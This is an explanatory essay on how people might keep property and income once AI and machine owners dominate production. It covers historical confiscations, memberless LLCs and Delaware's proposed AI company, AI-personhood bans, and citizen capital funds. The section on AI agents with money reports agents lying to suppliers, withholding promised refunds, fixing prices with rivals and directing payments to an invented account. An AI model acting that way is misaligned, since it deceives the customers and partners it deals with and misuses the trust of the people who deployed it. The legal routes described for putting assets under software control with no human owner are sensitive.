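The dissolution of the monasteries counts against Assadi's argument that AI systems would respect human property for fear of losing their own. Henry's government confiscated the property of a whole class of owners, and other landowners did not stop investing or rebel to protect the principle. Many bought the land, and when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let them keep it. English landowners evidently believed that confiscating monks' property did not threaten their own, and AI systems might believe the same about confiscating humans'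 property.

France's revolutionary government did the same with the Church's property, which was worth 50–60% of a year's national income, as Piketty told the Assemblée nationale. Both governments needed money badly, and in both countries the owner was an institution whose members had no personal fortune to defend. A foundation or a perpetual trust run by software would be in a similar position today. It would be safer only if it could help or threaten the government.

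### Native American land after 1887

Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, mostly in common. That year Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which authorised the president to divide reservations into private farms. The head of a household got 160 acres and other people got less. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. The government treated the land left over after allotment as surplus and opened much of it to settlers.

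By 1934 about 48 million acres remained. Some 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land or related cessions, so most of the loss happened before any individual owner had made a decision. Tribes often had little choice. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could dispose of tribal land even if a treaty required the tribe's consent.

Individual owners lost about 27 million more acres, roughly two thirds of what they had received. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent, and they sometimes did so without the owner asking. The owner could then sell the plot, borrow against it or lose it for unpaid property tax. Many families had little cash income and could lose the farm over a small tax bill. Others sold to buy food or were defrauded. The acreage figures do not separate willing sales from forced ones.

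Inheritance weakened the hold of owners who kept their land in trust. If an owner died without a will, the heirs usually received shares of the whole plot instead of separate pieces. With four heirs in each generation, a 160-acre farm has 64 owners after three generations, each with a claim to every acre. That many owners could almost never agree on how to farm the land, so it was usually leased to an outsider or, after a 1902 law allowed it, sold. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract that earned $1,080 a year in rent and had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents each.

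Allotment is the closest historical parallel to people holding legal title to something a stronger group wants. Tribal land became easier to lose once the law turned it into private property that a hungry or indebted family could sell. This supports Korinek's suggestion of a human reservation with land that people could use but not sell. But allotment also shows a weakness in that idea, because the government that promised to protect the reservations broke them up. Congress ended allotment in 1934 and kept the remaining trust land in trust indefinitely. When it settled land claims in Alaska in 1971, it used companies with Native shareholders instead.

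### Landowners after the Industrial Revolution

By the 1870s Britain had been industrialising for about a century, and factories, mines and railways produced far more than farms. Yet about 7,000 people owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, more than half of the richest people in Britain were landowners until about 1880. Tenant farmers ran the farms, and most landlords contributed little to production beyond the land and some investment in drainage and buildings.

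British landowners stayed rich during industrialization because land remained scarce while everyone else's output grew. More factory workers needed more food, and growing towns needed land. Families who owned coalfields or urban land did best. The Grosvenors, whose head is the Duke of Westminster, still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Landowners also dominated Parliament and kept tariffs on imported grain until 1846.

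The decline of British landowners began when steamships and railways brought cheap grain from the Americas. The price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and rents fell too. Wider voting rights weakened landowners in the House of Commons, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets. Britain made its tax on estates progressive in 1894, with a top rate of 8%, and raised the top rate to 40% in 1919. At that rate, two deaths in quick succession would leave a family with 36% of its fortune.

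Many English landowning families sold land after the First World War. The historian F. M. L. Thompson suggested that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later research found much less. A family that sold land did not necessarily lose its wealth, because it could put the money into shares. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

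The landowners kept most of their wealth for a century after industry overtook them, and some have kept it for two. This is encouraging for people who expect to live on their assets after machines take over production. But the landowners were protected by owning land, which nobody could make more of, and today's typical small investor owns very little of it. They also wrote the laws during the century when they were most secure. They lost that political advantage within a few decades once other people could vote, and in an automated economy the people who gain power might be machine owners.

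### Successors who were human and needed workers

The new owners in these records were all people, and people die, spend money and divide their estates. That is part of why the Florentine gap closed. The new owners could also marry into the families they displaced, which machine owners could not do. In 1895 the American railway heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt married the Duke of Marlborough and brought $2.5 million in railway shares, which helped to save his palace.

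People who lost their property could also still work. Former monks became parish priests, and Native American families who had lost their farms worked on other people's, often for very poor pay. New landlords and factory owners needed labourers, soldiers and customers, which limited how badly they could treat people who owned nothing. Strikes, the vote and conscription then gave those people the power to reclaim part of the wealth, as they did in France and Germany after the wars. The records contain no case of an owning class that had no use for other people's work, so we cannot learn from them whether people who lost their property would recover if nobody needed their work.

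The change was also slow enough for people to adapt. British landowners had decades to move their wealth from wheat farming into shares, and French families who started with nothing had thirty years of fast growth in which to build up savings. Even after the monasteries fell in four years, the economy worked much as before. If machines took over production within a decade or two, owners would have far less time to notice which assets still mattered, and people without assets would have little time to save for any.

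## Can a machine own property today? The law and early trials

Medieval monasteries could own land for centuries because lawyers treated a religious house as a person separate from its monks. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), scholars usually credit the idea to a commentary Pope Innocent IV wrote in 1250. Innocent thought an institution had different rights from a human being because it had no soul. Modern law still distinguishes natural persons, who are humans, from juristic persons, such as companies and charities, which can own property, make contracts and go to court.

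AI systems are not legal persons. As LoPucki (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Entities*, a program is property, however intelligent it is, and property cannot own anything. Software that orders supplies does so on behalf of the person or company using it. It isn't a legal agent either, because American agency law requires both the agent and the principal, the party the agent acts for, to be persons, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*.

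Lawmakers can give legal rights to almost anything. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave them to the Snohomish River, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). No American state has done the same for AI systems, so an AI system today would need a company to hold its assets.

### Putting software in charge of a company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company that no human owns. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are its members. Corporation law traditionally prescribed boards and annual meetings, but LLC law leaves most of a company's internal rules to a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

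1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software depends on.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software still owns nothing, but the LLC can own property that only the software controls. The software does not need to be very sophisticated. Bayern suggests a program that brokers online storage, with a lawyer on retainer to respond to any lawsuits.

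The last step is difficult because, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change.

If a court ruled that an LLC must have a member, the founder could use two LLCs that own each other, much as Manfred's companies do in *Accelerando*. Each would join the other as a member before the founder left both, so each would always have one. LoPucki doubts that the statutes Bayern cites allow a memberless LLC, but thinks this pair would work.

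Bayern's other alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless. An LLC could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to join and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If it also paid 20 of them to promise to always vote no, at most 980 could ever vote yes, so no change could pass and the software would stay in charge.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, thinks courts would not recognise an LLC without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members stops being an LLC. He also thinks judges would find it absurd to read laws written for people as allowing a company with nobody behind it.

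Bayern answers that definitions do not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules provide for periods when an LLC has no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for adding one. These points are a good reply to the claim that a memberless company is impossible, but they are weaker evidence that legislators would tolerate a permanent one, because such rules mainly let lawyers prepare "shelf" companies for later buyers.

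Bayern's practical argument is more persuasive. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. A judge who dissolved the company would have to decide who got the house. After paying its debts, an LLC normally distributes what remains to its members, and this one has none. The seller has already received a fair price, and the neighbours have lost nothing they could sue over. Even after dissolution, the LLC would continue to exist while someone settled its affairs, which can take years.

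Only one state would need to accept the method. American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed, so a company formed in a permissive state could operate in the others.

LoPucki agrees that software can control companies, but finds this alarming. He expects such companies to do best in crime, because prison and death do not deter software. He also doubts that governments could stop them, because states and small countries compete to register companies, and a government that imposed strict checks would lose business to others. Company fees and taxes supplied about 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004.

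When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not ask who owned the companies they registered. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. His point about detection therefore still holds for American companies.

No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has formed one, since operating agreements are private. Bayern still maintained in 2021 that the method already works, in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations*. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks AI probably could not start an LLC because the process involves "human touches", according to Government Technology. Her objection does not apply to Bayern's method, in which a human does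 all the paperwork before leaving the company.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where 68% of Fortune 500 companies had their legal home in 2022, may soon create a type of company managed by an AI agent. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would allow this "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the law firm Fasken, reports that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

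Unlike Bayern's LLC, an AIC would have to have an owner. The draft's main rules on ownership are:

- An AIC has exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware company or trust, and dissolves if it has none.
- The member receives any profits the AIC pays out and whatever remains when it closes.
- The member chooses the AI agent, can change its abilities and training, and can dissolve the company.
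- One AIC cannot be the member of another.

The AI agent would therefore control the assets without owning them. These rules don't require an AIC to pay out its profits, so it could reinvest them all for decades, but its growing value would belong to the member.

Even with the ban on AICs owning each other, an AIC could have no human owners. Its member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft's definition of a member does not require that LLC to have a human owner. A founder could form Bayern's pair of LLCs and let one of them own an AIC. For now, a committee of officials and appointed experts would have to approve each application, and each applicant would need a human contact. This loophole would matter more if Delaware later opened the form to everyone.

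The committee would admit companies only to a 30-month trial scheme. Each AIC would have to hold enough capital, log its actions, and tell trading partners that they were dealing with a test company. It could do any lawful business except banking. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that AI-run business will happen anyway, and that without a legal form it will move offshore or onto anonymous networks. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the scheme, so he has a commercial interest in it.

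Most critics worry about liability more than ownership. The member would not have to pay an AIC's debts unless the member had underfunded it, used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or let it work outside its stated purpose. In WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, the law professor Christopher Bruner objects that Delaware has no overall plan for the harm such companies might do. James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable.

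Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, makes a more general objection in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. If a single company with $10 million causes $1 million of harm, its victims can collect the full amount. If the owner splits it into 100 companies with $100,000 each and one causes the same harm, the victims can collect only a tenth. Many of the companies may also run on the same AI model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once.

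Some supporters of AI-run companies want humans to keep owning them. Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose an "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. The company would own the computing power its AI systems need, which would give those systems a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. Arbel and co-authors expect such a company to respond to the threat of lawsuits as a rational firm would. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and require a natural person to control every AI system. They think companies run only by machines would gradually lead to humans losing power.

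### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

While Delaware considers AI-run companies, other states are passing or debating laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review counted at least nine states with such laws or bills in June 2026. Hoel and Aguirre wrote in November that "at least four" states had an explicit ban.

| State | What AI systems may not have or do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
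| Idaho | Be a legal person | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Be a legal person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Be a legal person | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June |
| Oklahoma | Be a legal person | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March |
| Ohio | Be a legal person, own property, marry or lead a business | In a House committee in March and still pending in June |
| Missouri | Be a legal person, own property, marry, or be a company manager or director | Heard by a Senate committee in March and still pending in June |
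| South Carolina, Tennessee, Washington | Be a legal person | Bills pending in June |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* aims "to declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient and to prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood". Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the official summary, says that an AI system could not bear liability but its users could. A Missouri bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. The state's chamber of commerce told senators that the bill's unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

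The sponsors mostly want to stop people from blaming software. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsors the Ohio bill, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed" (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and gave the example of a self-driving car company that blames a crash on its AI (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Kentucky lawmaker is seeking a similar rule for people who use AI to commit crimes (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026).

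Pope Leo XIV raised the same concern on 30 October 2026, telling AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems risk obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have property rights partly to keep humans safe. A law that denied AI systems personhood for all purposes would rule out their proposal, but it might also make companies easier to hold responsible for accidents.

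A ban on AI personhood alone would barely affect Bayern's method, since the LLC, already a legal person, owns everything. The Ohio and Missouri bills would come closer to stopping it by keeping AI systems out of management. But a Delaware company doing business in Ohio would probably still follow Delaware's rules about who manages it. A company could also appoint a human director who approved whatever its software recommended. A state would have to check that every chain of ownership ended with a human to prevent companies without human owners, and none of these bills requires that check.

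Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks the laws are too permanent. None has an expiry date or requires a scientific review, even though AI is changing quickly. He proposes a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to decide again. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, brought the Utah challenge and argues that the law violates the separation of powers.

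### Wealth that no individual owns

The law already allows a fortune to have no full owner, even without AI. In a purpose trust, the trustees must spend or manage the money to pursue a set aim, and there are no beneficiaries who can sue them, as there are in an ordinary trust. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust and the rest to a non-profit that spends the dividends on environmental causes.

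Foundations can control much larger companies. Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three quarters of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but little more than a quarter of the shares. LoPucki points out that an American non-profit corporation can have no members, and its directors then choose their own successors. Such a corporation has no owner, but humans still make its decisions and decide who benefits.

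Family trusts can also now last indefinitely in some states. The rule against perpetuities traditionally limited trusts in English and American law to roughly a lifetime plus 21 years. South Dakota dropped the rule in 1983, Delaware did so for most assets in 1995, and many other states have abolished or greatly relaxed it. A federal tax on gifts to grandchildren, which Congress put in its modern form in 1986, encouraged the change. Money that was exempt from this tax when it entered a long-lasting trust could avoid estate taxes for as long as the trust continued. States competed for trust business much as LoPucki says they compete for companies.

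A trustee must be a legal person, so an AI system cannot serve as one. A trust company can, and it could follow an AI system's advice on every investment. The beneficiaries would still have legal claims against the company, but nobody has such claims against Bayern's pair of LLCs.

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, gives control to people who do not own its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, although the trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly, according to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public. A single share, held through a company owned by its seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders will have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

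The arrangement separates control from income, but the wealth still has owners because shareholders keep their financial stake in the company. It would be a problem for anyone relying on shares to protect them in an automated economy, because shareholders without votes cannot make a company pay dividends. A board could probably reinvest profits for fifty years instead.

### AI agents with real and simulated money

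A legal way to hold assets is useful to an AI system only if the system can keep and increase them. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses, began with a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. The best model in the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844. But every model failed badly in some runs, often because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. One agent concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

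In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over a simulated year, in a harder version of the test. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The agent promised customers refunds that it did not send, lied to suppliers about competing offers, and fixed prices with rival agents. That rate of growth could not continue for long, because a vending machine has only so many customers. The test measures whether an agent can run a small business without losing track of it, which is much easier than investing a large fortune.

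In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests but gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

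In a second phase later that year, newer models and stricter procedures largely ended the weekly losses. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less because it approved most requests for generous treatment. When The Wall Street Journal tested a version in its newsroom, journalists used forged company documents to persuade the agents to give goods away, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. The agents in these trials usually lost money because people persuaded them to part with it, and a machine owner with a large fortune would attract much more determined fraud.

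Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026, with a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and an AI manager called Luna. Luna chose the stock and interviewed human staff. Andon Labs legally employs the staff because Luna cannot be a party to a contract. Claudius, the AI agent in Project Vend, also had no legal claim to any profit.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for businesses. Many customer agents accepted the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Some models also paid businesses that sent them manipulative messages. A machine owner with these weaknesses would lose wealth to faster or less honest agents, although its developers could probably reduce them considerably through training.

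Financial trading requires no shop or staff. In late 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, four of the six had lost money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. The contest was far too short to separate skill from luck, but the large losses suggest that several models took much larger risks than the Kelly rule would recommend. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to what AI systems can earn now.

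Cryptocurrency is the asset that software can most easily control without a legal owner's help. The network lets any holder of a wallet's secret key spend what is in it, without checking whether the holder is a person. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the New Zealand artist and programmer Andy Ayrey. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, supporters sent it tokens, and its holdings were at one point worth more than $1 million.

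Truth Terminal got rich through gifts and a speculative bubble while people managed its affairs, so its success is weak evidence that an AI system can invest well. Ayrey has said he wants a non-profit to look after the project until governments recognise AI systems as legal persons. Until then, an AI system that held its own key would control the money only as long as nobody else obtained the key. If a thief emptied the wallet, the system could not sue to get the money back.

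## Schemes that gave every citizen a share of capital

Governments have several times used the law to make whole populations owners of capital at once. They have handed out both sellable and unsellable shares, and they have set up common funds that pay residents or support the public budget.

### Equal vouchers in Czechoslovakia and Russia

When communist rule ended, the Czechoslovak state owned almost every company, and few citizens had the savings to buy one. From 1992 it sold each adult a booklet of 1,000 investment points for 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages. People could bid the points for shares but not redeem them for cash. After the country split, the Czech Republic held another round. The two Czech rounds covered close to 1,700 firms and drew more than six million bidders, according to *Investment Privatization*.

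Most people did not know which companies to pick, so they gave their points to investment funds, which collected about 70% of the points in the first wave. These citizens then held a small claim on a fund, and the fund's managers voted on how to run the companies.

Fund managers had little reason to run the funds well. Suppose a fund owned 20% of a factory and paid its manager 2% of the fund's assets each year. If the manager made the factory worth 100 more, the fund would gain 20 and the manager 0.4 a year. The manager could make far more by having the factory sell its output cheaply to their own private firm, a practice Czechs called tunnelling.

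Looters could also outbid honest owners for control, as *Russian privatization and corporate governance* points out. If a company is worth 100, an honest buyer values 40% of its shares at 40. A buyer who can use that stake to take 70 out of the company gets the 70 plus 40% of the remaining 30, or 82.

Control of the voucher firms became concentrated within a few years. Kočenda, in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, found that ownership was already quite concentrated by 1996 and that the largest owner was decisive. Kočenda and Valachy (2002), in *Firm Ownership Structures*, found that concentration kept rising until 1999 among every type of owner except banks.

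Russia began its programme in October 1992 and, unlike Czechoslovakia, let people sell their vouchers for cash. It offered 148 million vouchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Each had a face value of about $25, and holders had until July 1994 to buy into their own employer, bid at a public auction or join a fund, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. By the World Bank's count, the programme moved between 12,000 and 14,000 large and medium-sized enterprises out of state ownership. Russia soon had more shareholders than the United States.

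The Moscow Times reported that about 30% of Russians sold their vouchers and an estimated 46% invested them. If 1% of the population had bought all the vouchers that were sold, that 1% would have held 31% of the total less than two years after everyone started with an equal share.

Managers and workers gained more than outside investors, because they could buy shares in their own firms in closed sales at much lower prices. The funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership of the privatised firms, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds*. From 1995 the government also used stakes in some of the largest oil and metal companies as security for bank loans, and the banks then acquired many of those stakes cheaply. Vouchers therefore only partly explain the fortunes of Russia's richest businessmen.

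The World Bank later concluded that "faith in the voucher approach was misplaced" and that it should have looked for concentrated owners earlier. It was mainly concerned with how badly the firms were run. Someone who wants ownership to stay widely spread would object to concentrated owners even if they ran the firms well.

Both countries had weak courts and poor citizens, so their experience does not prove that equal shares that people can sell always end up in a few hands. But the Russians who sold their shares could still earn wages and, at least in principle, buy shares again, an option people would not have in an economy without wages.

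### Shares that Alaska Natives could not sell

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave Alaska Natives shares in new Native-owned corporations and barred them from selling those shares. Oil companies wanted to build a pipeline across land that Alaska Natives claimed. Congress extinguished the claims and in return gave the corporations 44 million acres and $962.5 million (Blair 2016, *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*). Twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations shared the land and money. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, received only money.

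Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, people with at least a quarter Alaska Native ancestry who were alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol to receive 100 shares in a regional corporation. Villagers received another 100 in a village corporation. Holders may give shares to close relatives or leave them to anyone, but only heirs who are Natives or descendants of Natives can vote. Creditors cannot seize the shares.

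The ban on sales was due to expire after 20 years. In 1988 Congress extended it until a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and by 2016 none had. The corporations have therefore kept their Native owners for half a century, whereas families lost most of the land they received under allotment.

The ban on selling shares did not protect shareholders from business failures. At least two regional corporations went bankrupt, and the thirteenth had been insolvent since 2007, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Shareholders in the thirteenth could not have sold their shares even if they had seen the trouble coming, and the state dissolved it in 2013. The others also had help that ordinary companies do not get. In the 1980s Congress let them sell their tax losses, and it later gave them advantages in winning federal contracts.

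Where people enrolled made a large difference to their income. In 2010 the regional corporations paid between $2.35 and $64.26 a share, so a holder of 100 shares received from $235 to $6,426. The gap would probably have been wider without a rule that makes each regional corporation share 70% of its timber and mineral revenue with all twelve. Sealaska (2026) paid its holders $29.7 million in one spring distribution, of which $23.1 million came from this shared revenue and only $3 million from its own businesses.

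### Born after the cut-off

The 1971 act is the clearest real case of birth and inheritance deciding who belongs to an owning group. A baby born on 19 December 1971 received no shares, even if an older sibling had some.

*ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (Alaska Public Media, 2021) describes Justin Mitchak Gatten, then 37, who was renting an ageing metal hut outside Utqiaġvik with his wife and four children. The village corporation there owns 340 square miles and offers building plots to original shareholders. Gatten did not qualify because he had inherited his 10 shares from his mother. The corporation paid about $2,000 that year on a full holding, so his 10 shares would have brought in about $200. He could still work, but in an economy without wages that $200 might have been his whole income.

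Since 1988 shareholders have been able to vote to issue new shares to people born later. Doing so reduces their own income, because the same profits are divided among more shares. Some holders also think they have earned their larger share. In 2021 Afognak, a village corporation near Kodiak, was paying about $20,000 a year on 100 shares, partly because its early shareholders had gone without dividends so that it could invest its timber earnings. Gerad Godfrey, a former board member, opposes new shares even though he was born in 1972 and watched three older siblings collect dividends.

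Shareholder support for admitting descendants to Bristol Bay Native Corporation rose from 27% in a 1984 survey to 72% in a 2024 poll, according to Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024). It was already 69% in 2014, but half of the respondents that year said their support depended on their own dividends being safe. By 2024 about 60% of shareholders had received their shares by gift or inheritance, and many probably had relatives without shares. The corporation's chief executive said in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) that about 86% voted in favour in October 2025.

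The Bristol Bay corporation will give descendants 20 shares each, a fifth of what their grandparents received. It began with about 5,500 holders and 550,000 shares, and expects up to 12,000 descendants to qualify. If total dividends stayed the same and were split equally among all shares, giving 12,000 descendants 20 shares each would cut the payment per share by 30%, while giving them 100 each would cut it by 69%.

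Two other regional corporations held similar votes that month and set different eligibility rules. Chugach admits only original shareholders' children aged 18 or over and gives them 50 shares each, according to Chugach's *Opening the Rolls*. It has set aside 100,000 shares, enough for 2,000 people. Bering Straits also gives 50 shares each but admits lineal descendants of any generation and any age, according to Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025).

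According to White's *A Tradition of Belonging*, nine of the twelve regional corporations now offer shares to descendants. In 2021 only about half a dozen of the more than 150 village corporations did, partly because surveys, lawyers and actuaries are expensive. Shareholders sometimes vote to admit descendants even when dividends are high. Arctic Slope, which paid the $64.26, had admitted people born after 1971, and its membership had nearly tripled by 2012.

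Shareholders do not always agree with the people who run their corporations. In Alaska's 2026 Senate election, the association of regional corporations endorsed the Republican, Dan Sullivan. His opponent, Mary Peltola, won, and four districts with Native majorities supplied more than half of her margin, according to KYUK's *Alaska Natives powered Peltola’s Senate win. Now they want to be heard* (2026).

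### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska also pays a yearly dividend to all its residents. According to Commonwealth North (2026), voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. The state's first dividend plan would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it favoured long-standing residents, so everyone now gets the same amount.

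Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Some people with felony convictions lose a year's payment. Children qualify for their own payments, and their parents apply on their behalf.

The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $85.1 billion in June 2025, or roughly $115,000 per resident, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. Each year the state can draw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. This draw provides more than 66% of the state's general revenue, according to the corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, so the dividend competes with schools and other services for the same money.

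For decades a formula gave Alaska's residents about half of the fund's average earnings. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker cut the expected dividend from about $2,052 to $1,022, as the state legislator McCabe recounts in *How does the PFD belong to you?*. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the constitution does not guarantee the dividend and that the legislature must approve it each year.

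Payments have swung widely since then. They fell from $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-off energy payment, to $1,312 a year later, according to the Juneau Empire. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that the $1,000 paid in 2025 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation and used only about a sixth of that year's draw. For 2026 the governor proposed about $3,600, which would have used about half of the state's savings. The legislature settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy bills, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

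The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no change in the share of people who worked, while the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The economist Matthew Berman estimated that the dividend reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans by roughly a fifth. The employment findings are good evidence that a small payment does not make people stop working, but weak evidence about people who live entirely on a dividend, because Alaska's was too small to live on.

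### Norway's fund

Norway saves its oil and gas income in a fund that was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or $2.35 trillion, at the end of September 2026, according to Para's *Norveç Varlık Fonu zarar açıkladı* (2026). That is about $420,000 per resident. The fund owns on average 1.5% of the world's listed shares, in more than 7,100 companies outside Norway.

Norwegians have no individual accounts in the fund and receive no dividend from it. The government spends part of the fund through the national budget, under a guideline of drawing about 3% of its value a year over time. In May 2026 it planned to draw 579 billion kroner that year, or 2.7%, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski rząd chce zmieniać budżet* (2026). This is about $11,000 per resident. The finance ministry wants the draw clearly below 3% in good years, to leave room for a crisis. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's value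 fell by 670 billion kroner, more than the year's planned draw.

Norway's constitution does not require governments to follow the guideline, but they have mostly done so, even though minority governments must negotiate their budgets with other parties. Norway is also rich and collects plenty of other taxes, so its politicians have had less reason than Alaska's to take extra money from the fund.

### How much a fund can safely pay

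A fund that earns a return r and pays out a fraction p of its value each year grows at r − p. If all the capital in the economy grows at g, the fund keeps its share of the total only if r − p is at least g. The highest safe payout is therefore:

safe payout rate = return − growth of total capital

With a return of 10% and growth of 8%, the safe rate is 2%. A fund of $200,000 per person earns $20,000 per person in the first year, but it can safely pay out only $4,000 and must reinvest the other $16,000. The table compares this with higher payouts, for a constant population.

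| Payout rate | Payment in the first year | Payment 50 years later | Fund's share of all capital 50 years later, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4,000 | $188,000 | 100% |
| 5% | $10,000 | $115,000 | 24% |
| 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 | 2% |

The 5% fund pays more than the 2% fund for about 33 years, so voters who care mainly about their own lifetimes could reasonably prefer it. Their payments would keep rising even as the fund's share of capital shrank, though land and energy might become harder to afford.

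Fast growth makes the safe payout small because growth comes largely from other owners' saving. If they reinvest 80% of a 10% return, total capital grows by 8%, and the fund must also reinvest 80% to keep its share, leaving 2% to pay out. If they reinvest 95%, the safe payout falls to 0.5%, or $1,000 per person. If machine owners held nearly everything else and spent nothing, the payout would fall to almost zero.

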